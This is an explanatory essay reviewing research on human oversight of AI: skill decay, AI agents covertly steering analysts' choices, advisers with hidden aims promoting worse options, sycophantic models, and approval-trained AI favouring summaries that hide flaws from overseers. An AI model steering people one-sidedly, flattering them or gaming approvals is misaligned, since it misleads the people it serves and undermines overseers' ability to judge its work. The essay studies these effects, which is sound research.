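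The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who weren't randomly assigned to their training. Doctors vary a lot. Before they had used AI, the seven less experienced doctors in Norway ranged from 22% to 46%, although on a different measure. Two groups of three could easily differ by five percentage points just because one included a particularly good doctor.

Still, this kind of AI might plausibly teach well, because it marks a spot on the screen but the trainee has to examine it and decide whether it is a growth. An AI that gives the answer leaves the trainee much less to do. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that even false alarms may help, because trainees get into the habit of checking carefully.

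Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this difference in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics and then took an exam without help. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version, and the rest with only their notes and textbook. The tutoring version had the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

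| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many students with the plain chatbot asked it for the answers. The tutoring version prevented most of the harm, but its benefit during practice, though much larger than the plain chatbot's, didn't carry over to the exam either. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were far ahead. Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutoring version withheld answers and had the correct ones to work from, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

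Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. In an experiment that Anthropic published, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two short programs using Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. All of them knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could. The engineers with AI scored 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored 67%. The group with AI also finished the programs about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

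The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill these engineers would need if they later supervised a coding agent. The engineers who worked without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned.

Some people who used the AI still learned well. Those who asked it only about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it had written, averaged 65% or more on the quiz. Those who handed over the coding or kept asking the AI to fix their errors averaged below 40%. But each group had only a few people, and they had chosen how to use the AI. The engineers who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable, and might have done well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it measured what people learned in about an hour, not how skilled they would be after a year.

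In the two randomised experiments, learners did worse when they could use the AI instead of working through the task themselves, and the harm was small or absent when they still had to do that work. The results for the Polish trainees are consistent with this, although that study could not establish it alone. A law firm that wants trainees to become good reviewers of AI-drafted contracts should probably worry less about trainees using AI than about them never having to work out what a clause should say.

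### Do people notice?

Overseers who know their skills are declining can ask for practice or hand difficult cases to someone else. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay…?*, Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that people often won't know, because they mistake the good results they get with an AI for evidence of their own ability. This argument is based on earlier research on automation and learning, and the paper reports no experiment testing it.

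The best support comes from the mathematics students. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam than students without AI, but did not think they had learned less. Because the study had a randomised comparison group, it can show that students misjudged the AI's effect on them. However, it concerns learning, not the loss of an existing skill.

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew all five manoeuvres below the standard required for an American airline pilot's certificate. This shows that they were overconfident, but not that automation was the cause, because people also overrate skills that have never been automated, and nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers.

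The accounting firm also fits the claim, because its staff and managers recognised the problem only after the software had gone. But people are sometimes aware that they may be losing skill. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code. One security engineer described a solution from the AI as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. The survey did not test anyone's skill, so these employees may have been right to worry or may only have been repeating a common fear.

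People can also know they are out of practice without knowing how much it matters. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues readily said that they never practised navigating by radio beacon. So the claim that people fail to notice effects on their own skill is plausible, and fairly well supported for learners over a short period. For experienced people who lose a skill over months or years, the evidence is little more than the accounting case and overconfidence among some pilots.

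### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that overseeing degrades the abilities it requires. Whether this is true depends partly on whom the overseer is compared with. Someone who checks an AI's work gets less practice than someone who does the work themselves, and the evidence from pilots and accountants suggests that this weakens their skills. But someone who checks carefully may keep more skill than someone who hands the work over and thinks about other things.

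Casner and colleagues asked 16 pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they were flying fully by hand. Those whose minds wandered more when using the automation were worse at the mental tasks of flying without it. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising, which would mean that the pilots lost skill because they had stopped overseeing properly. This is tentative because the sample was small, and weaker pilots may simply daydream more.

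Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about using AI, and some of it involves tasks very different from checking an agent's work. In one experiment they cite, for example, people who wrote essays with a chatbot showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Lower brain activity while a machine does part of the work doesn't necessarily mean lasting harm, just as a slower heartbeat on a bus than on a bicycle doesn't mean the passenger has become unfit. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study, whose findings are uncertain. The Norwegian results, which came out before their paper, make a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors look less likely.

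The claims about attention are better supported. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. This lapse of attention is a direct effect of monitoring and makes oversight worse, but it is not a loss of skill.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. These are good reasons to expect that overseeing agents will be difficult, but weaker reasons to expect that it will make people less skilled, since people can get better at a job they still find hard.

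Overseers may also gain skill from the work. A person who checks an AI's drafts every day, and finds out which ones were wrong, could learn where it tends to fail even while becoming slower at writing drafts alone. Tests of unaided performance would miss that gain. To find out whether people get worse at overseeing, researchers would also have to measure whether people catch fewer of the AI's errors after months of checking. None of the studies described here did that with people whose only job was to supervise an AI. Casner and colleagues came closest when they made instruments fail, but they tested each pilot only once.

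The evidence therefore best supports a narrower claim, that people who rely on a machine for years tend to get worse at the parts of the work they no longer practise or think about, and are then probably less able to notice when the machine gets those parts wrong. Nobody has yet shown that careful supervision has this effect. Bainbridge's concern about the next generation may prove more serious, because the experienced pilots and doctors in these studies had learned their work largely by doing it themselves, while a programmer whose first job is to approve an agent's code may never have gained such skill.

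## Does working with AI change what overseers think is right?

Overseers can keep their skill and attention but gradually come to judge cases as the AI does. This is hard to detect when a case has more than one defensible answer. If a radiologist misses a bleed, a later scan may reveal the error. But suppose a teacher gives an essay 68 because an AI suggested it, and other good teachers would have given it anything from 62 to 72. Checking the mark would reveal no error, even if the teacher hadn't judged the essay at all.

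We can't tell from measures of decision quality whether the teacher did. We can't calculate a catch rate because the AI's output isn't clearly wrong. The acceptance rate doesn't help either, because a teacher who read every line might also have settled on 68.

Researchers can measure how much an AI influences overseers, without deciding what the right judgement is, by choosing the AI's opinion at random. For example, grading software might suggest a mark of 64 for an essay to half of a group of teachers and 70 for the same essay to the other half. If the teachers judge for themselves, both halves should give about the same average mark. A gap between the averages shows how much the AI influenced them.

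### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this method in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Anthropic, October 2026) with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each analyst spent about an hour using the coding agent Claude Code to study data on a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to roll out a farm advisory service to all members or discontinue it, and thought the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The analysts were using AI in their own work rather than supervising it full time, but they were responsible for the final report.

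The board had not defined productivity, and the analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. Such choices can determine the result. In an invented example, nine small farms produce 10 tonnes each and one large farm produces 210. The service raises output by 6% on the small farms and 1% on the large one. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5.5%, and the board should roll out the service. If farms are weighted by output, the gain is 2.5%, and the board should discontinue it. Both figures are correct, since the first is the gain for the typical farm and the second is the gain in the cooperative's total output.

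For each of the four choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. It was not allowed to lie or falsify data, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) gives the figure for each choice.

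| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or a direct comparison adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |

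Some analysts would have chosen the agent's option anyway, so Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference averaged 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). So in about seven decisions out of ten, the analyst would have chosen the other method if the coin had landed the other way, assuming nobody chose an option just to defy the agent.

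In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. According to 新智元, Tamkin described one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code but argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

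Experience, education and lower trust in AI did not reliably protect people, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from any of these. The analysts were all new to agriculture and might have argued more about a subject they knew.

### Small choices, large consequences

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured rolling out the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing it. The researchers estimated the difference at 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). The agent also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that their own estimate did not support, but that result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

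By the time analysts reached the recommendation, they had little left to decide, because their estimate was either above the board's threshold or below it. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service using only the sides the coin had assigned on the four methods. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% figure comes from at most 50 analysts, so a repeat of the trial could easily produce a lower one.

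A manager who checked only whether each recommendation followed from its estimate would therefore have missed most of the agent's influence. Checking the analysis for mistakes would not have revealed it either, since both options were sound. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the data scientist Stephen Turner (2026) worries that an analysis can look reasonable while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

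Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious mistakes in their method or code, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI. Those 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. Because they chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the others in skill or habits. Still, a firm that judged the work only by serious errors would have good reason to give everyone the agent, and it would not learn from its error count that a coin flip had decided most of the choices of method.

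### Persuaded, or just going along?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent convinced the analysts that its option was better, or whether the analysts had no strong view and went along with the agent to get the job finished. The difference matters because an analyst who is convinced will probably use the same method on the next project, with or without the agent.

A survey after the task offers some evidence that the agent persuaded analysts. They had to explain each choice without looking back at the conversation, and 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four methods were about as confident in their recommendation (an average rating of 71 out of 100) as those who had gone against it at least once (73).

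However, someone who had merely gone along would probably have given similar answers, because most people asked to justify a choice use whatever good argument they have recently heard. In the conversations, many analysts seem not to have thought much about the alternatives. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about other options, according to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The analyst who had spent 40 minutes on a plan also sounds more resigned than convinced.

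Many analysts may have got their first opinion, for example about weighting farms, from the agent rather than changing one they already held. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which also affects people on tasks with known answers.

People may also come to agree with an AI because they don't argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Geoff Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI has no real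 opinions or that its position is fixed, which suggests that they saw little point in trying to persuade it. These were casual conversations, and an analyst responsible for a report might argue harder.

Experiments with physicians, reported in July 2026, suggest that an AI can change what professionals believe as well as what they choose. The beliefs of the 223 physicians followed the AI's wrong classifications even when the patient's data contradicted them. The researchers could tell those beliefs were mistaken because they knew the right classification. If the analysts' beliefs changed in the same way, there would be no right answer to check them against.

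### Why the explanations left out the agent

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had not forgotten what happened. The survey question was why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone can answer that honestly without saying who suggested the option.

People can fail to recognise what influences their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The listed price affected experienced estate agents' valuations as much as it affected students'. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

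The omission makes written explanations poor evidence of independent judgement, whatever the reason for it. An employer who requires overseers to justify every approval might receive clear, sensible reasons that all came from the AI. Asking overseers for the best case for the option they rejected would be more informative. KIberblick reports that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so an analyst who could explain this had probably thought about it independently.

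### How much of this would happen with an ordinary agent?

The hidden instructions probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. If an ordinary agent mentioned both methods and left the choice open, analysts might have followed it less often. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. Jana Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. An immigration caseworker with firm views about asylum might be harder to influence than an analyst with no particular opinion about crop yields.

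The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. The late registration is not much of a worry for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the weaker results on the recommendation.

It may also have been reasonable for participants to accept the assistant's suggestion. If two methods are equally good, an analyst can use the one a capable assistant suggests and spend the time on something else. This may explain many of the cases in which analysts had no view, but it fits less well with those who had taken a side and then switched. It also assumes that the choice didn't matter, but a different method could change the advice to the board.

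Ordinary agents still favour some options over others. When the researchers ran the task with an unmodified agent, it chose the same five options, one for each method and one for the recommendation, in 91% of runs. With two options at each of five points, there are 32 possible combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any given one about 3% of the time. The simulations don't show how far an unmodified agent would sway an analyst, but they do show that any influence would tend to push all analysts in the same direction. In the trial, by contrast, the coin flips pushed some analysts one way and some the other, so the effects roughly cancelled out across the group.

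### When reviewers share one AI

Organisations often ask several people to review an important decision, but agreement between them is less reassuring if they all consulted the same AI. Suppose five reviewers each choose between two equally defensible methods. If they choose independently and are equally likely to pick either method, all five will agree about 6% of the time. If they all use an AI that favours one method, and each follows it 86% of the time, all five will agree about 47% of the time. Someone who did not know about the AI could easily take their agreement as a sign that the method was clearly better.

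IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, particularly in AI safety research. If several teams use the same model to help them decide whether AI systems are safe, its tendencies could affect all of their conclusions, and the teams would no longer be independent checks on one another.

Using reviewers who disagree with one another may not be enough to prevent this. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) builds on an earlier project in which many research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' beliefs were a major reason their estimates differed. In the new study, two coding agents hardly changed their estimates when told to hold an anti-immigration view. One agent's average went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Reviewers on opposite sides of the immigration debate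 might therefore get nearly the same analysis from such an agent, even if they told it what they believed.

That could be an improvement if it kept politics out of the results. But disagreement between the human teams was also useful because it showed readers that the answer depended on how the researchers did the analysis. If teams got identical results because they shared an agent, readers wouldn't see this dependence, even though other methods would be just as defensible.

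Instructions about belief have affected other agents much more. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given personas with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, on questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. This greater effect may come from the tasks or from how the instructions described the beliefs. If an agent adapted to its user's beliefs in this way, each reviewer would get an analysis that supported what they already thought, and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

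### Graders who thought they were correcting a machine

People sometimes object more to a recommendation because they believe it came from an AI. *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in *PNAS Nexus*. Education experts graded the same student work and saw the same recommended grades. The researchers told some of them that the recommendations came from an AI and others that they came from a human grader.

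When a recommended grade was harsher than the experts would have given, they raised it more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap in fairness was 22% larger among experts who believed they were overseeing an AI. We can't tell from this figure alone how much students would notice, because a 22% increase in a small gap may not change many grades. But two students with identical work and identical recommendations could get different grades because the grader believed that only one of the recommendations came from an AI.

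It is hard to say which group of experts judged better, because those who thought they were correcting an AI may have been too quick to dismiss a strict but fair grade, and those who thought they were correcting a colleague may have been too polite to change an unfair one. In terms of signal detection theory, labelling the grader as an AI or a colleague seems to have shifted the experts' threshold for objecting, without necessarily changing their idea of good work.

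This result may be compatible with the trial of analysts, who gave way to the AI most of the time. The grading experiment compared two labels, so it cannot show how often experts would follow an AI overall. They could have accepted most of its grades and still corrected the harsh ones more than they would have corrected a colleague's. The two groups may also have behaved differently because the experts already had a firm standard for grading, whereas many analysts had not yet formed a view on the choices they faced. The analysts also heard the agent's arguments, and may have judged those more than their source.

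### Does the change last?

An AI's influence matters less if people return to their own judgement as soon as they stop working with it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) studied whether people absorb an AI's bias. In one experiment, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether, on average, the faces looked more happy or more sad. People began with a slight tendency to answer "sad", and an AI trained on their answers had a much stronger one.

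New participants then gave their own answer for each set of faces before they saw the AI's answer. Over time these first answers changed too, with the share of "sad" answers rising from about half to about 56%. The participants seem to have learned the AI's bias and applied it themselves, since they could not have copied an answer they hadn't yet seen.

This shows that a bias can carry over from one case to the next, but not how long it would last without the AI, because the AI kept giving its answers throughout that part of the experiment. A snap judgement about faces may also be easier to change than a teacher's idea of a good essay, formed over years of reading.

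Researchers could test whether the influence lasts by inviting the analysts back a month later and giving them a similar problem without the agent. If those whose agent had argued for weighting farms by production still preferred that method, the influence would have lasted. This would also help distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who went along just to finish the task, since the second group would have little reason to repeat the agent's choice. Some might repeat it out of habit, so the researchers would also need to ask for their reasons.

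### When is influence bad?

An AI changing someone's opinion does not by itself show that anything went wrong. Good advisers change people's minds, and an analyst should sometimes switch methods after hearing a strong argument.

Bad influence is clearest when it leaves people with a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each problem had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial problems, 87% of participants still called the simpler of these advisers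 helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Asking people whether they were happy with the advice would therefore have revealed little of the harm.

That standard can't be applied to the farming trial, where both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", which it did without lying. A barrister also argues for only one side, but everyone in court knows this and hears the other side afterwards. People usually expect an adviser to mention a serious alternative, so one-sided advice can mislead them even when every sentence is true.

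A stricter test is whether people would reach the same view after hearing the best case for each side. The analysts whose choice of method followed the coin flip often fail this test. The coin determined only which side they heard, while the data and the arguments for both methods stayed the same. Someone who had weighed both cases would usually have chosen the same method however the coin landed, unless they found the two almost exactly balanced.

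Much human advice would fail this standard too. The trial had no group who worked with a human colleague, and a confident colleague who spoke first might have swayed the analysts just as much. But a popular AI's habits can affect thousands of analyses, far more than one colleague's would. A preference for one sound method over another may do no harm in any single report but still leave a field with too little variety in its methods.

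Influence may also be more acceptable when people know about it and have agreed to who sets its direction. Lasser imagines a company that openly writes its values into the instructions for its staff's AI agents but leaves employees free to make individual decisions. Voters might choose some of the instructions for agents that do government work. Lasser worries, though, that this could produce a "monoculture" of decisions prone to catastrophic failure, and that AI companies could build in similar influence that nobody else can see.

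Some overseers are needed for their independent judgement, and even good influence from an AI defeats that purpose. A hospital that asks for a second opinion wants to know what another doctor concludes from the same evidence. If both doctors have heard the same persuasive case from the same AI, the second may sincerely agree with the first, and may well be right, but the hospital learns much less from their agreement than it thinks.

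## How can oversight be judged when the AI knows more than the overseer?

A patient either has a disease or doesn't, but the person checking an AI's diagnosis may be unable to tell which, even with the patient's full record. They may then reject the AI's answer without having a better one, or approve it without knowing whether it is right.

### Physicians and a diagnostic AI

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* in which an AI system called MAI-DxO diagnosed hard cases far more accurately than physicians did. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The physician or AI system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to commit to an answer. A language model supplies results from the full case record and invents realistic ones for tests the record lacks. Another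 AI system scores the final diagnosis against the documented one.

ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) gives these results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians were generalists working individually, and a team of specialists might have done better. On the complex cases they could consult textbooks and online references, and without those they scored only 22%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

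Suppose a hospital gave MAI-DxO 1,000 cases like the complex ones. The AI alone would diagnose about 832 correctly. If a physician replaced its diagnosis with their own in 200 cases picked at random, they would discard about 166 correct diagnoses and add about 72, leaving 738 correct in total.

A physician would probably choose better than at random, but they would need to choose very well to do any good. By the formula for overseen accuracy, they must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. Suppose they can find the right answer in 36% of the cases the AI gets wrong, which is generous because those are probably the hardest. They must then spoil no more than about 7% of its right diagnoses. If they are also right 36% of the time in the cases the AI gets right, they would have missed 64% of those diagnoses on their own. They must therefore accept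 most of the right diagnoses that they would not have reached themselves.

Physicians may be able to judge the AI's suggestions, because recognising a good diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it. A doctor who would never have considered a rare infection may see at once that it explains the fever, the rash and the recent trip abroad. The scores are for physicians and the AI working separately, so they don't show how well physicians would judge those suggestions.

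The AI's lead might also shrink outside a simulation. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the AI's assessments of patients with physicians' assessments. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real past cases from Beth Israel's emergency department.

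A hospital could respond by accepting every diagnosis the AI makes. That would probably be better than carelessly overruling the AI, but it would leave about 168 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 complex cases, and nobody would notice if that number rose.

### Testing judges who don't know the answer

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same problem in training. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their outputs, and those ratings become unreliable when people can't tell which outputs are right. One proposed remedy, called "scalable" or "amplified" oversight, is to have AI help people rate the outputs.

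Researchers test ways of helping overseers by using questions whose answers the researchers know but the judges don't. The judges stand in for overseers who know less than the AI. Researchers give the help to some judges and not to others, then check the judges' answers against the known ones to compare how often each group is right.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The method is meant to let a judge recognise an error they couldn't have found alone, because the opposing AI points it out. For example, one AI might argue that a lease lets the tenant leave after six months, and the other might quote the clause that requires a year, so the judge has to read only that clause.

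In the first experiments with human judges, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one turn, and later of two, did not help the judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A year later, Michael and colleagues reported that debate did help people supervise unreliable experts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, review these experiments and two from 2024. They conclude that debate has helped when the AIs had knowledge the judge lacked, but little otherwise, and that extra turns have added nothing.

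This pattern is plausible, because a judge who hasn't read the document learns something new from every quotation the AIs provide. If everyone has the same evidence and the judge can't interpret it, two confident arguments may leave the judge as unsure as before. The physicians in Microsoft's study could ask for the same kinds of information as the AI, so much of their difficulty probably lay in knowing what to ask for and what the results meant. Debate may help less with that kind of difficulty than the more encouraging experiments suggest, although it could still bring out medical facts that a physician didn't know.

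An AI can also help by criticising an output. Jain and colleagues describe results for CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. An AI critic that reports more flaws also tends to report more that don't exist, so the person still has to decide which objections are real.

### The kinds of help that led people astray

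Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested several ways of helping people with a task that AI already did better. Participants recruited online judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. For each of 1,918 sentences, the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the right answer. An AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for participants working alone.

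The researchers first looked for sentences on which people might still improve on the AI. They ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how far the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several unaided participants was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

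Next, the researchers showed nine groups different parts of the AI's work and gave a tenth group no help. The table shows how often individuals in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences. The 45% is estimated from the other figures.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
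| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong. Their overall score didn't differ significantly from that of people with no help, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the harm. Seeing the extra material made people much less likely to correct the AI's errors, which is the main reason for having human overseers.

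Showing people the AI's verdict and a confidence score, without its reasoning, also led them to rely too much on the AI, even though the scores were a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Another Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), had warned that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI.

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The participants still had to decide what the quotations implied. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have found useful evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion from it.

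One group saw a simple form of debate, in which one AI output gave arguments that the sentence was accurate and another gave arguments that it was inaccurate. They were right 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from people with no help. Debate neither misled them when the AI was wrong nor helped them when it was right. They may have ignored the arguments, because they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, so this is weak evidence against debate in general.

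In a follow-up, the researchers offered participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided participants when the AI was wrong. Since the bonus gave them good reason to make an effort, this suggests they weren't just trying to save it.

When the researchers gave people the low-confidence sentences along with quotations, took a majority vote and left the other sentences to the AI, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the cut-off for low confidence using the same sentences they used to measure the results, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

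This arrangement works only if people are better than the AI on some recognisable set of cases. For complex diagnoses, where the AI leads generalists by 47 percentage points, that set may be small or hard to find. But Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate about their own preferences. An AI that identifies a cancer better than any doctor still has to find out whether the patient wants surgery.

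### Judging alone afterwards

A judge's accuracy with help doesn't show how the help affects the judge's own skill and judgement. Someone who reads AI debates for a year might get better at spotting weak arguments, or might stop looking for evidence themselves.

The fact-checking experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. When Jain and colleagues later repeated the unaided test with the same pool of participants, individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. But many participants had practised since the first test, some with help and some without, and some had done fact-checking for other research teams. Those who came back may also have been more capable. The researchers did not isolate the effect of past help, which could have either raised or lowered participants' unaided accuracy.

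With a fairly small change to the design, the researchers could have checked whether people who had seen verdicts learned less than people who had seen only quotations. Each of the ten groups had seen only one kind of help, or none, during that round, so the researchers could have tested every group unaided before anyone took part in anything else. The experiment with Turkish mathematics students gives some reason to expect less learning from verdicts, since the chatbot that gave answers harmed learning and the one that gave hints did not. But fact-checking is a different skill, and a few hours of it may be too little to show an effect.

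Practice also changed which help was useful. On the 280 sentences, the more practised participants were right 74.1% of the time unaided, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its confidence score, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. An employer who tests an oversight tool only when staff are new could therefore end up with experienced staff who are less accurate with the tool than without it.

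All of these experiments depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Jain and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI improves, because researchers will struggle to find experts whose answers are better than the AI's. Sometimes the right answer becomes clear later. A biopsy or the course of an illness may settle a diagnosis that no doctor could have confirmed at the time, and a hospital that tracks such cases can then score both the AI and the people who overruled it. Where the right answer never becomes clear, researchers can only test a method on easier questions and hope that the results carry over.

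### When approvals train the AI

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right may still influence what the AI learns. Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on tired overseers' approvals would favour output that is easy to skim, and that this could become a feedback loop. The AI would produce more confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking, so the next round of approvals would contain even less information about whether the plans were good.

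An invented example shows how this could happen without any developer wanting it. Suppose 90% of an agent's plans are sound, and overseers approve all of those. When the agent sets out its plans in full, overseers notice and reject 40% of the flawed ones, so they approve 96% of all plans. When it gives smooth summaries, they catch only 10% of the flawed ones and approve 99% of all plans. Training that rewards approval would favour the summaries, even if summarising reduced the share of sound plans to 88%, because overseers would still approve nearly 99%.

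Even well-rested overseers may miss most of the flaws in a plausible plan if the AI knows much more than they do.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and argue for it without testing it. The research they cite supports some of the steps. One study found that sycophantic models, which tend to agree with their users, endorsed users' actions more often than other people would, and that users preferred and trusted those models. Sharma and colleagues found real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, and the users rated those conversations favourably. In both studies, people approved of something that may not have been good for them.

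In the fact-checking experiment, when the AI's verdict was wrong, unaided participants reached the same wrong verdict 38.5% of the time. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did so about 55% of the time. If a developer had used the second group's ratings to train the fact-checker, more than half of the ratings of its wrong verdicts would have rewarded the error.

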